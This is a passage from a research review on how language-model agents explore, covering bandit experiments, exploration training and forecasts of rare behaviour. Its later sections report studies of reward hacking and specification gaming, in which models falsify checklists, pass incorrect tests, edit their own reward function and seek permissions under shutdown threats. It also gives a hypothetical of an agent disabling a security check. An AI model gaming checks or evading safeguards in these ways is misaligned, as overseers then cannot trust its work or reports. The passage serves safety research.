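| Example runs by UCB (better of two formats) | 50.2% | 56.4% | 60.7% | 25.0% |
| UCB itself | 90.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

On the ordinary bandit tasks, UCB's numbers helped no more than a plain summary. They helped far more on the film tasks, where estimating a film's value for a new user requires a regression over all the earlier results. The form of UCB used there assumes a linear reward function, and the researchers had designed the rewards to fit that assumption, so its numbers would probably be worse on real ratings.

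Even with the numbers in the prompt, Flash explored badly. Over 1,000 rounds, it chose the best arm 17% of the time, compared with 11% when given a summary and 65% for UCB. But in the experiment with two simulated peers, giving Qwen2.5-7B the finished UCB scores stopped it from favoring the worse peer. Qwen only had to pick the larger of two totals, while Flash had to do up to 20 additions. The difference may also come from the wording of the prompts.

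Putting five example UCB runs in the prompt helped Flash, but Pro did worse with them than with the numbers alone, especially on the film tasks. The researchers suggest that the examples disrupted the larger model's reasoning. Flash also gained more from examples from easy tasks than from hard ones (50.2% against 43.0%), so this method needs tuning for each model.

### Choosing among the model's own suggestions

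Gurjar and colleagues leave the suggestions to the model but take the final choice away from it. Their method, DORA Explorer, works with any open model and needs no training. In text games, each step proceeds as follows:

1. The model decides whether to explore. If it decides not to, it takes its most likely action as usual.
2. If it explores, it sets a number λ, which controls how strongly the choice favors the top suggestions.
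3. It writes a list of 20 possible actions. The software removes any that the agent has already tried in the same situation.
4. The software scores each remaining action by how likely the model finds its wording, with a penalty if some words are much less likely than others.
5. The software draws one action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score).

If two actions have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the software picks the higher-scoring one 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% of the time at λ = 2, and practically always at λ = 40. Raising the temperature, by contrast, adds randomness to each word separately, which may reword the same action or produce a command the game can't parse.

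The task was the five-arm bandit from the 2024 experiments, extended to 500 rounds, with λ rising from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule. The language-model results below come from 20 runs of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Runs with a suffix failure | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
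| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but a temperature of 1.5 produced most of the same improvement. The researchers also designed DORA's schedule knowing that a bandit task calls for exploring early and exploiting late, so the model did not have to work out when to explore.

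DORA's advantage over raising the temperature is much clearer in text games, where an action is a whole phrase. On TextWorld, a set of cooking games, Llama's score fell from 39% at temperature 0 to 14% at temperature 1 and 0% at 1.5, while DORA reached about 45% in the same comparison. Across the four models, DORA beat the best of five prompting methods by 4 to 14 points on TextWorld and by 1 to 9 points on ScienceWorld.

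DORA also reduced loops, in which an agent repeats an action it has already tried in the same situation. With a plain prompt, Llama entered 612 loops on TextWorld and escaped 0.5% of them, meaning it reached a new situation within three steps. With DORA, it entered 185 loops and escaped 19.5%. Part of this improvement comes directly from DORA's software removing actions the agent has already tried.

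Variety alone did not produce the higher scores. When the software picked at random from the same lists of suggestions, Llama did worse than with a plain prompt. Gumaan found that preventing a small model from repeating failed calls made it try other actions but did not help it solve more tasks. New actions also need to be sensible, and DORA's score helps by filtering out badly formed ones.

But the score measures how natural an action seems to the model, not how much the agent would learn from it. If the right action gets a low score, DORA will rarely choose it. The method also needs the probability of each word, which isn't available for most commercial models. It made little difference on the hardest games. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, three of the four models went from zero to 2.8%, equivalent to one success in 36 attempts. On Jericho, a collection of long games written for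 people, no model with DORA scored above 5.2%, and at least one prompting method did slightly better for each model.

### Training on examples of good exploration

Changing the model's weights is the most invasive remedy. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on records of UCB's choices, training it to predict UCB's next action from the history. This raised Flash's win rate on the ordinary bandit tasks from 27.7% to 65.6%, above every version of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Training with UCB's numbers in the history raised Flash's win rate on the film tasks to 89.3%, close to UCB's 96.4%.

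The skill carried over to harder tasks of the same kind. After training only on easy tasks with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard tasks with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given a summary. But performance depended heavily on the format of the training data. Flash reached 65.6% after training on raw histories but only 28.3% after training on condensed ones.

Training a model to imitate an exploration algorithm requires a good algorithm, which rarely exists outside simple tasks. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model's results, and it reduced the regret of small Gemma models on bandit games. But whether this training improves exploration depends on what the developer rewards.

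### Training on tasks can narrow exploration

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much models explore when they have no task. They placed each model in a simulated environment, told it to learn as much as possible, and allowed up to 100 steps. The environments were ALFWorld (a household simulation), ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a crafting game). The researchers extracted a list of locations, objects and possible actions from each environment's internal data, and calculated the share that each model discovered.

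Qwen3-4B discovered an average of 28.5% before extra training and 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completed tasks. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's figure from 22.2% to 12.6%. Much larger models did better without extra training. GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%.

Part of the decline came from agents stopping sooner. After task training, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 9 steps, down from 50. In one example from the paper, a task-trained model looked around a bedroom and immediately declared it was done. A model that has learned to act only in pursuit of a goal may stop early without one, so the lower figure doesn't prove that it would explore less when a task required it. But its behavior on real tasks also suggests weaker exploration. In failed attempts, 63% of the task-trained agent's actions were repeats, and it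 never recovered from an error.

As a remedy, the model practiced pure exploration once for every five attempts at a task, and its reward for exploring was the share of the list it discovered. The table gives average task success across the three environments. In the "after exploring" columns, the agent first explored without a task and wrote notes, which the harness then added to its prompt.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
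|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training alone doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate, even though it never rewarded completing a task. The model presumably learned how the environments worked and which commands they accepted. Adding exploration training to task training raised the success rate by about 3 points and made the notes useful. Agents trained on both also repeated themselves less (repeats made up 25% of their actions in failed attempts) and recovered from a fifth of their errors.

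Some exploration practice during training improved task performance, but too much reduced it. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 84.6% of direct attempts after training on the task alone. Success rose to 90.5% when training included one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, but fell to 60.9% with ten exploration attempts for every task attempt.

Brief or careless exploration can leave an agent worse off than no exploration. Ye and colleagues gave notes from different explorers to the same untrained Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 points and notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0, while notes from the small open models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2. Even the explorer with mixed training produced harmful notes when it explored for only ten steps. Incomplete notes may encourage an agent to rely on false assumptions about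 its surroundings.

To test whether the training carried over, the researchers altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing the steps needed before using them, or adding similar-looking distractors. Performance dropped less for the agent trained on both exploration and tasks than for the one trained only on tasks, and the former did best when it could explore first. But these tests were variations on an environment from its training. The exploration reward also requires a complete list of what there is to discover, which a simulator can provide but most real workplaces can't.

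### Training models to reason for longer

Reinforcement learning can also encourage a model to consider more possibilities before it answers. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, call this exploration too, but the model tries out and checks ideas only in its written reasoning, without acting in an environment.

They argue that a model has to write at length to cover many ideas, but rarely does so by chance. If the model has at least a small probability ε of stopping at each token, its probability of reaching length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1), which falls exponentially as L grows. Very long attempts are therefore rare during training, so there are few chances to reward them.

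Their remedy penalizes wrong answers that are too short. Each problem has a target length, set somewhat above the model's original length. A wrong answer that falls 3,000 tokens short of the target loses 0.1 points. Correct answers are not penalized for length. Rewarding length alone led the model to repeat itself, so another penalty applies when the same ten-token sequence appears more than ten times.

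With the best variant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.4% after the same reinforcement learning without the new penalties. The average on three tests of science and general knowledge rose by about 1.5 points, though the score on one of them, GPQA, fell from 48.5% to 47.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore in mathematics, the subject of the training.

We don't yet know whether it would help an agent explore an environment. Wang and colleagues measure exploration by counting distinct ten-token sequences, a count that increases with new wording as well as new ideas. In the button-testing game, more reasoning helped models draw conclusions from evidence far more than it helped them choose which evidence to collect.

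### Missing ability and unused ability

If a remedy adds no information and doesn't change the model's weights, any improvement must come from an ability the model already had. The record of the grid map meets both conditions, and it raised the success rates of two fairly weak models to nearly 90% or higher. They could choose sensible moves when given an accurate map, but couldn't reliably maintain the map themselves. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept its earlier reasoning. A model's low score in a bare harness is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in a better one.

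Parallel runs don't provide such evidence about the model, because four runs can succeed as a group even when each commits to the first route it finds, as on the tree task.

The older and smaller models, at least, seem to lack the ability to decide how long to keep testing uncertain options. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely found the best arm even with UCB's numbers in its prompt, and the small Qwen models explored little even when exploring was their only instruction. Both improved after training, the Qwen models after at most 300 steps, so their weak exploration had more to do with what they had learned than with their size. Claude Opus 4.5 explored thoroughly when only instructed to, which suggests that stronger models acquire much of this ability from their general training.

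The bandit training transferred to harder bandits, and the household training transferred to altered households. It is less clear how much further either would transfer, because neither study tested its models in an unrelated kind of environment.

Some failures have little to do with exploration. With DORA, Llama reached many more new situations on AlfWorld but still completed almost none of the tasks. Exploring more does little for an agent that can't plan a sequence of steps or recognize what it has found.

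## When weak exploration prevents a discovery and when it delays it

An agent that explores too little misses good options, and it can miss harmful ones for the same reason. How much weak exploration protects against harmful strategies depends on how an agent comes to adopt such a strategy and on how many runs could find it.

### From a first try to a habit

An agent adopts a harmful strategy by trying it, noticing that it works, and continuing to use it. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass a set of tests, and a security check makes one test fail. The agent could switch off the check, see that the test now passes, and do the same whenever a security check stops it from completing a task.

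Weak exploration mainly reduces how often an agent first tries a useful strategy. Suppose an agent tries the strategy in one run out of 10,000, notices the benefit in a tenth of those runs, and keeps using it in a tenth of the runs where it notices. It then adopts the strategy in one run in a million. If it tried the strategy a tenth as often, it would adopt it a tenth as often too.

Weak exploration can also limit the second step if the benefit is unreliable. If a strategy works 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one try has a 30% chance of seeing it work, while an agent that tries it five times has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of seeing it work at least once.

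At the third step, weak exploration has the opposite effect, because an agent that stays with the first strategy that works will also stay with a harmful one that works. The model's values may still lead it to reject the strategy as wrong, or an outside safeguard such as a monitor may block the action.

An agent can cause some kinds of harm just by trying an action, whether or not it learns anything from the result. Deleting the only copy of a database is one example.

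### How more runs offset rarer finds

Let p be the probability that a single run finds and adopts a harmful strategy. As with the parallel runs on search tasks, the probability that at least one of n independent runs does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of a find in one run | Number of runs | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 63% |
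| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 63% |

Over a million runs, cutting p, the chance of a find per run, from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the chance of at least one find from 63% to 9.5%. That is a large gain in safety, but ten times as many runs bring the chance back to 63%. Use would reach that level after about 3.3 doublings, which would take about 20 months if it doubled every six months.

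*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for harmful answers. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average. About 37% of days would pass without one, but fewer than 0.1% of weeks would.

The formula also shows when weak exploration prevents a discovery in practice. If p is one in a trillion and a model completes a billion runs before its developer retires it, the chance of at least one find is about 0.1%. But if the developer could expect a hundred finds over the model's lifetime, a tenfold cut in p would still leave ten expected finds, and at least one would be almost certain.

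Whether weak exploration prevents harm or only delays it depends partly on the kind of harm. If each discovery does limited damage and stays within its own run, a tenfold cut in p prevents 90% of the harm at any scale. But the same cut only delays the harm if one discovery is enough for a disaster, or if one discovery spreads to other runs.

### When copies share a blind spot

Copies of the same model aren't fully independent, because they share weights and often the same prompt and harness. In the bandit experiments with single-token answers, for example, the models almost always tried the arm labeled X first. If every copy overlooks the same option, a million runs may find no more than a single run would.

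Suppose that in half of all situations, every copy has a blind spot for the harmful strategy, so p is zero. In the other half, p is one in a million. Then

P = 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

A million runs in one such situation give a 32% probability of discovery, and ten million give just under 50%. More runs can't raise it above 50% unless the model, the prompt or the harness changes. If a new model had an independent 50% chance of a blind spot, the limit would rise to 75%. Related models probably share many blind spots, so the true limit would be lower.

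This limit applies to one situation, but a widely used agent works in many. If an agent had a 50% chance of a blind spot in each of ten unrelated situations, the chance of it having one in all ten would be about one in a thousand.

The chance of success per attempt also varies between real problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the formula on repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get models to break their safety rules on 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged across problems, that chance fell much more slowly, because a small share of problems had tiny success probabilities and stayed unsolved for many attempts.

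Suppose, for example, that success probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. After k attempts at each problem, an average of 1 / (k + 1) of the problems remain unsolved, so nine attempts leave 10%. If every problem instead had a success probability of 0.5, nine attempts would leave only about 0.2%. Agents may likewise find harmful strategies quickly in the few situations where they are easy to reach, and much more slowly elsewhere.

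In practice, it is hard to tell a blind spot from a very small probability. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose only from 0.3% to 17.9%.

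Olmo may have blind spots for the remaining 82% of requests, or harmful answers may be too rare to appear in 10,000 tries. If none appears, the probability of a harmful answer could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or around 300 in a million. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so a blind spot with one prompt may disappear with another. Their experiments tested answers to harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about strategies that agents discover while working.

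### How one find reaches other runs

Shared memory breaks independence in the other direction, because an agent that reads about a strategy in another agent's notes doesn't need to discover it. Suppose a million runs happen one after another, each with a one-in-a-million chance of finding a strategy on its own. If a tenth of the runs after the first discovery copy the strategy from shared notes, the expected number of runs that use it rises from one to about 37,000.

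Cutting p tenfold lowers the second figure to about 4,800. Weak exploration still helps, because the first discovery tends to come later or not at all, but it doesn't stop the copying. The notes also give the developer one place to look for the strategy and remove it.

Training can spread a discovery even further, since every copy of the finished model shares the same weights. Ye and colleagues trained their small models for up to 300 steps with 128 attempts per step, or at most 38,400 attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a strategy, a run of that length would have a 98% chance of finding it at least once. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, the run's chance would be about 4%, and a larger training run would raise it.

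Their training method also gives rare successes a lot of weight. It compares attempts in groups of eight and adjusts the model according to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one attempt scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the successful attempt's positive adjustment is seven times as large as each failure's negative adjustment. The adjustment is the same whether the success came from good work or from a harmful shortcut that went undetected in scoring. A single update changes the weights only slightly, so a strategy usually has to recur before the model uses it regularly.

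### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

Developers would like to estimate p before releasing a model, but direct testing works badly for very rare events. A developer would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from much smaller tests. They drop the assumption that p is the same everywhere and give each query its own probability of producing the behavior. The chance that at least one of n queries does so is then

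1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The method measures these probabilities for a small set of queries, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model assigns to a specific answer. It then projects how the largest probabilities will grow as the number of queries rises. This projection assumes that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

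For example, suppose the highest probability of a behavior is 10⁻⁴ among 100 queries and 10⁻³ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives an exponent of 2.25 for 10,000 queries, or a probability of about 0.6%, and once more gives about 2% for 100,000. A behavior that looked negligible in the test would therefore appear regularly for the riskiest query in a larger deployment.

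Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

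Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output can still be far off. With 1,000 test queries, their average error was 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of 20. When the chance is small, it rises in proportion to the number of queries, so this error corresponds to more than four doublings of use, while a tenfold cut in p would offset only 3.3. Jones and colleagues also assume the queries after release are of the same kind as those in the test. Agents that explore better might break this assumption by reaching situations the test didn't include.

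Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a more realistic kind of test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates after release.

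The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of specification gaming, in which a model scores well in a way its designer did not intend. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. These differences are a bigger problem for agents, which depend heavily on tools.

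This kind of simulation can't reliably measure very rare behavior. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it loses precision as events become rarer, and instead searches for the prompts most likely to cause severe behavior. In tests on 12 models, the estimated probabilities varied greatly with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes predicting when rare failures will emerge at scale from measuring the probability of one particular event. A developer who wants to know how long weak exploration will delay a harmful strategy needs the first kind of estimate, but would have to know which strategy to look for.

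### Strategies that need no trial

All these calculations assume that an agent finds a harmful strategy by trying things. But a model may have already learned the strategy from its training text, which includes descriptions of fraud, security flaws and ways to cheat on tests. It could then choose the strategy immediately because it predicts the strategy will work, which is exploitation in the sense used here.

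Weak exploration gives little protection against harmful strategies that a model can recall from memory. Suppose a model uses such a strategy from memory in 10 runs per million and discovers it by exploring in one run per million. If weaker exploration makes discovery ten times rarer, the total falls from 11 to 10.1 runs per million, or by about 8%.

Evidence from other areas suggests that models copy behavior from text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that two models followed reports of what other people had chosen, even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's real preferences. They warn that scientific papers about human biases could lead models to show the same biases. Their experiments concern economic choices, so they offer only an analogy for harmful strategies.

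General knowledge often leaves part of the search undone. A model may know that weak passwords are common but not which account has one, so it still has to explore, though over far fewer options. In the film recommendation experiment, for example, a short list from a language model gave the bandit algorithm a better start than a random list did.

Knowledge from text may also help at the third step. A text that describes fraud usually makes clear that fraud is wrong, so a model can recognize the strategy and refuse to use it. If a model finds a new harmful strategy by chance, both it and a monitor may fail to recognize the harm.

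### Brake, delay or hazard

The closest published argument for treating weak exploration as a brake comes from reinforcement learning theory. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they end up, in any environment a computer could simulate. It proves that such an agent must cause any given event unless the event becomes inaccessible to it. The paper focuses on the agent's own destruction, but the proof covers any event, including harm to others.

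The proof assumes that the agent can't get nearly perfect rewards forever. For any course of action, there is then a possible world that looks the same so far but would give perfect rewards if the agent tried that course once more. An agent that must do well in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying everything. If each try causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that k tries all fail is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero as k grows. This is the same calculation as for many runs, applied to one agent that never stops.

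Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can reasonably stop exploring. In their example, one action always pays 0.5. Another has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59, because that action might already pay. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never pay, and another try would lower its expected value to about 0.46 or less.

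This supports the brake view only in part. The theorem shows that unlimited exploration is dangerous, but an agent that explores less isn't necessarily safe. It can still cause the event, and a million copies make many more tries than one. The brake may also be temporary, since better harnesses and training can make agents explore more.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a person, and does so less and less over time. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. This allows useful exploration without leaving the choice of risks to the agent, so they aren't recommending weak exploration in general. The approach depends on a mentor who avoids the harmful action.

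On the second view, weak exploration only delays a discovery. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view. It argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release, because so many people use language models. The paper is about rare behavior in general and doesn't discuss exploration, but the same arithmetic applies to a discovery that each attempt has a small chance of making.

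A long enough delay can amount to prevention, because a developer may replace the model, close the loophole or improve its monitoring before an agent first finds the harmful strategy. Jones and colleagues want developers to use forecasts to fix rare failures before they occur. But the delay can also end suddenly. A new harness that made agents ten times as likely to try a harmful strategy would cancel 3.3 doublings' worth of delay on the day of its release.

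On the third view, weak exploration is a hazard because an agent may miss a safer option or stay with a harmful first choice. The most direct evidence is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small open models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) in simple grid worlds where the visible score didn't fully capture what the designers wanted. The models quickly found a shortcut that scored well, and training reinforced it before they had found the intended route. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it.

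Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration, but that explanation fits their boat race task better than their supervisor task. In the boat race, the models stepped back and forth over one square to collect points, scoring about 22. Completing laps would have scored about 50, so a model that found both strategies would have had a reason to switch to the intended one. In the supervisor task, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. When the supervisor was absent, the shortcut scored higher than the safe route, so a model that found the safe route would have had no reason to take it.

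More exploration makes an agent more likely to find the higher-scoring option, so weak exploration increases risk when that option is safe and reduces it when that option is harmful. Better scoring would therefore make exploration safer. An agent that settles on the first acceptable option will be safe or harmful depending on which option it finds first. Çağatan and Zhao note that they have not yet shown the same effect in agents that use tools or write code.

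Stopping exploration too early can cause harm even when no option is harmful in itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented social groups that didn't differ in any relevant way. The models developed biases about the groups anyway, and divided the tasks less fairly than people did. The NeurIPS version adds that the problem was worse with newer and larger models, and relates such biases to the balance between exploration and exploitation. An agent that gives a group no more tasks after a bad start makes the same mistake as Greedy on a bandit task, but here the mistake harms other people.

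Researchers who study exploration disagree about its risks too. In the impact statement of *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz and colleagues expect their work to make agents safer and more reliable by helping developers reduce premature commitment, and they know of no negative effect on society. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye and colleagues warn that better exploration may make agents more autonomous, and that agents better at discovering tools and rules could act in unexpected ways. They call for permission controls, monitoring, restricted environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

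Neither group tested these expectations. Both could be right, because JafariRaviz and colleagues are thinking of an agent that settles for a poor option when a better one exists, while Ye and colleagues are thinking of one that reaches an option its developers hadn't considered.

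## Tests of whether agents find harmful strategies

Researchers can test whether agents find strategies their designers didn't want by setting a task with an unintended route to a high score and counting how often agents take it. Most of these experiments measure specification gaming with mild consequences, such as a false report or a worthless result. A few measure conduct that would hurt other people, such as keeping prices high or taking another team's budget.

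The exploit rate, the share of runs in which the agent takes the route, combines two separate probabilities:

exploit rate = chance of finding the route × chance of using it once found

Suppose agent A finds a harmful strategy in 2% of runs and uses it half the time it finds it, while agent B finds it in 50% of runs and uses it 2% of the time. Both agents then use the strategy in 1% of runs. If a better harness raised both agents' chance of finding it to 80% and changed nothing else, A would use it in 40% of runs and B in only 1.6%. A's low rate was due to weak exploration, whereas B's is low mainly because B rarely uses the strategy after finding it.

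### The effect of training models to reason

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by an unintended action:

- **Customer service:** the model withholds a link for rating its work from angry customers more often than from friendly ones.
- **Email:** the model hides a message recommending a rival email assistant more often than a similar message about other software.
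- **Sales:** the model records an invalid sale to reach its quota.
- **Data entry:** the model invents an answer to a task whose description is missing.
- **Coding (two settings, with easy and hard problems):** the model writes code that passes every test, including one that the researchers made incorrect.
- **Multiple choice (two settings):** the model picks a wrong answer or an undesirable action that the prompt describes as high-scoring.

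All the frontier models tested exploited most of these settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In the customer service and email settings, the score is the difference between two rates, with negative differences counted as zero, so a model that treats both cases alike can still score above zero by chance.

To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model had a higher exploit rate in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 54%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate written reasoning. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding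 settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training involved code.

Some of this increase may come from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress on complicated tasks, such as data entry, to exploit anything. But a greater ability to find exploits can't explain the whole increase. Averaged across models, the rate rose in all but one setting, so it rose in at least one of the two multiple-choice settings, where the prompt reveals the exploit.

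*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger gap between two related models. The tasks involved data processing and programming, with shortcuts such as skipping a required check or copying an answer stored near the task files. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, and R1-Zero's training was mainly reinforcement learning. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

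Reinforcement learning can strengthen a loophole only if the model tries it and the scoring rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this on models trained with another language model as the judge. For each loophole, the paper multiplied how often the starting model tried it by how often the judge accepted it. In 5 of the 12 main training runs, the winning loophole had the highest product, even though the model tried one rival more often and the judge accepted another more often. In one case, the starting model tried the winning loophole only about three quarters as often as its rival, but the judge accepted it three times as often. A loophole that the model never tries has a product of zero, so weak exploration at the start of training can keep the model from learning it.

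### Reasoning effort and instructions not to exploit

More reasoning at inference time also raised exploit rates, but only slightly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models, and all six had a higher exploit rate at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in 64. But the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model had a lower exploit rate at high effort in at least one setting.

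The two Claude models also had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. Reasoning can lead a model to notice a loophole, but it can also lead it to reconsider an impulsive answer.

One of the two prompt changes the researchers then tried offered the model a way out of an impossible task, such as skipping it. This greatly reduced exploitation by the OpenAI and xAI models, but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher. In the data entry setting, it brought every model's rate below 3% except Grok's, which fell to 7%. It worked less well in the coding settings.

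The other change was an instruction not to use the specific exploit. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only modestly in the coding settings. Outside an experiment, a developer usually can't name every exploit in advance, so such instructions would probably help less.

### Routes that agents reach through feedback

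An agent that rarely finds a harmful strategy in one attempt may find it after several failures. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues tested this with that year's OpenAI models. In their main task, a model could reach the required score only by falsifying a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. After each failed attempt, the model received its score and an instruction to reflect on how to improve, then tried again with its earlier attempts still in the prompt.

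GPT-4o-mini never found the route in 10,000 separate single attempts, but found it in 2% of 512 runs with feedback. Other models' success rates rose from nearly 0% to as much as 97% with feedback. Extra attempts alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result. Even if its success rate per attempt were 3 in 10,000, about the highest that fits its single attempts, it would need about 67 independent attempts per run to reach 2%, and runs on similar tasks allowed 5 or 10 attempts.

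An earlier study of the same tasks speculated that some of these strategies might be too complex for a model to discover by exploring. With feedback, models did discover the strategy in the checklist task, but none altered its own reward function, the most serious strategy, from feedback alone. After training on successful attempts from runs with feedback, GPT-4o-mini altered its reward function in two of three training runs, though only rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts, but two of those three training runs ended early because they produced too few successful examples.

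The feedback may have changed which strategies the models were willing to use as well as which ones they found. The models learned from it that honest work had scored badly, and no honest route to a high score existed. The reflection step also matters, because small models tend to repeat failed calls. Gumaan concludes that extra attempts are useful only if the harness makes them differ.

*COBALT* (2026) gave models coding tasks with incorrect tests they couldn't change and let them revise their code over several rounds. Even the latest models often moved away from the intended solution to satisfy the tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used similar coding settings, with three attempts and feedback after each. But in both cases, the feedback shows the model what the faulty test requires, so the model has little to discover.

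### Shortcuts in longer tasks

In *SysAdmin* (2026), Azarm, Wei and Nambiar put seven models in charge of a simulated server. Each run was one long conversation with ten tasks, and the agent saw the results of automated tests as it worked. The researchers varied whether the prompt threatened to shut the agent down for a low pass rate, and whether it warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts. They mainly looked for power-seeking, such as taking unnecessary permissions, and estimated that it occurred in 0% to 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model.

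A language-model judge also scored specification gaming from 0 to 1. For five of the models, the table gives the average score over all four conditions and the range of completion rates.

| Model | Tasks completed | Specification-gaming score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 0.084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 0.027 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 31–43% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20–38% | 0.089 |

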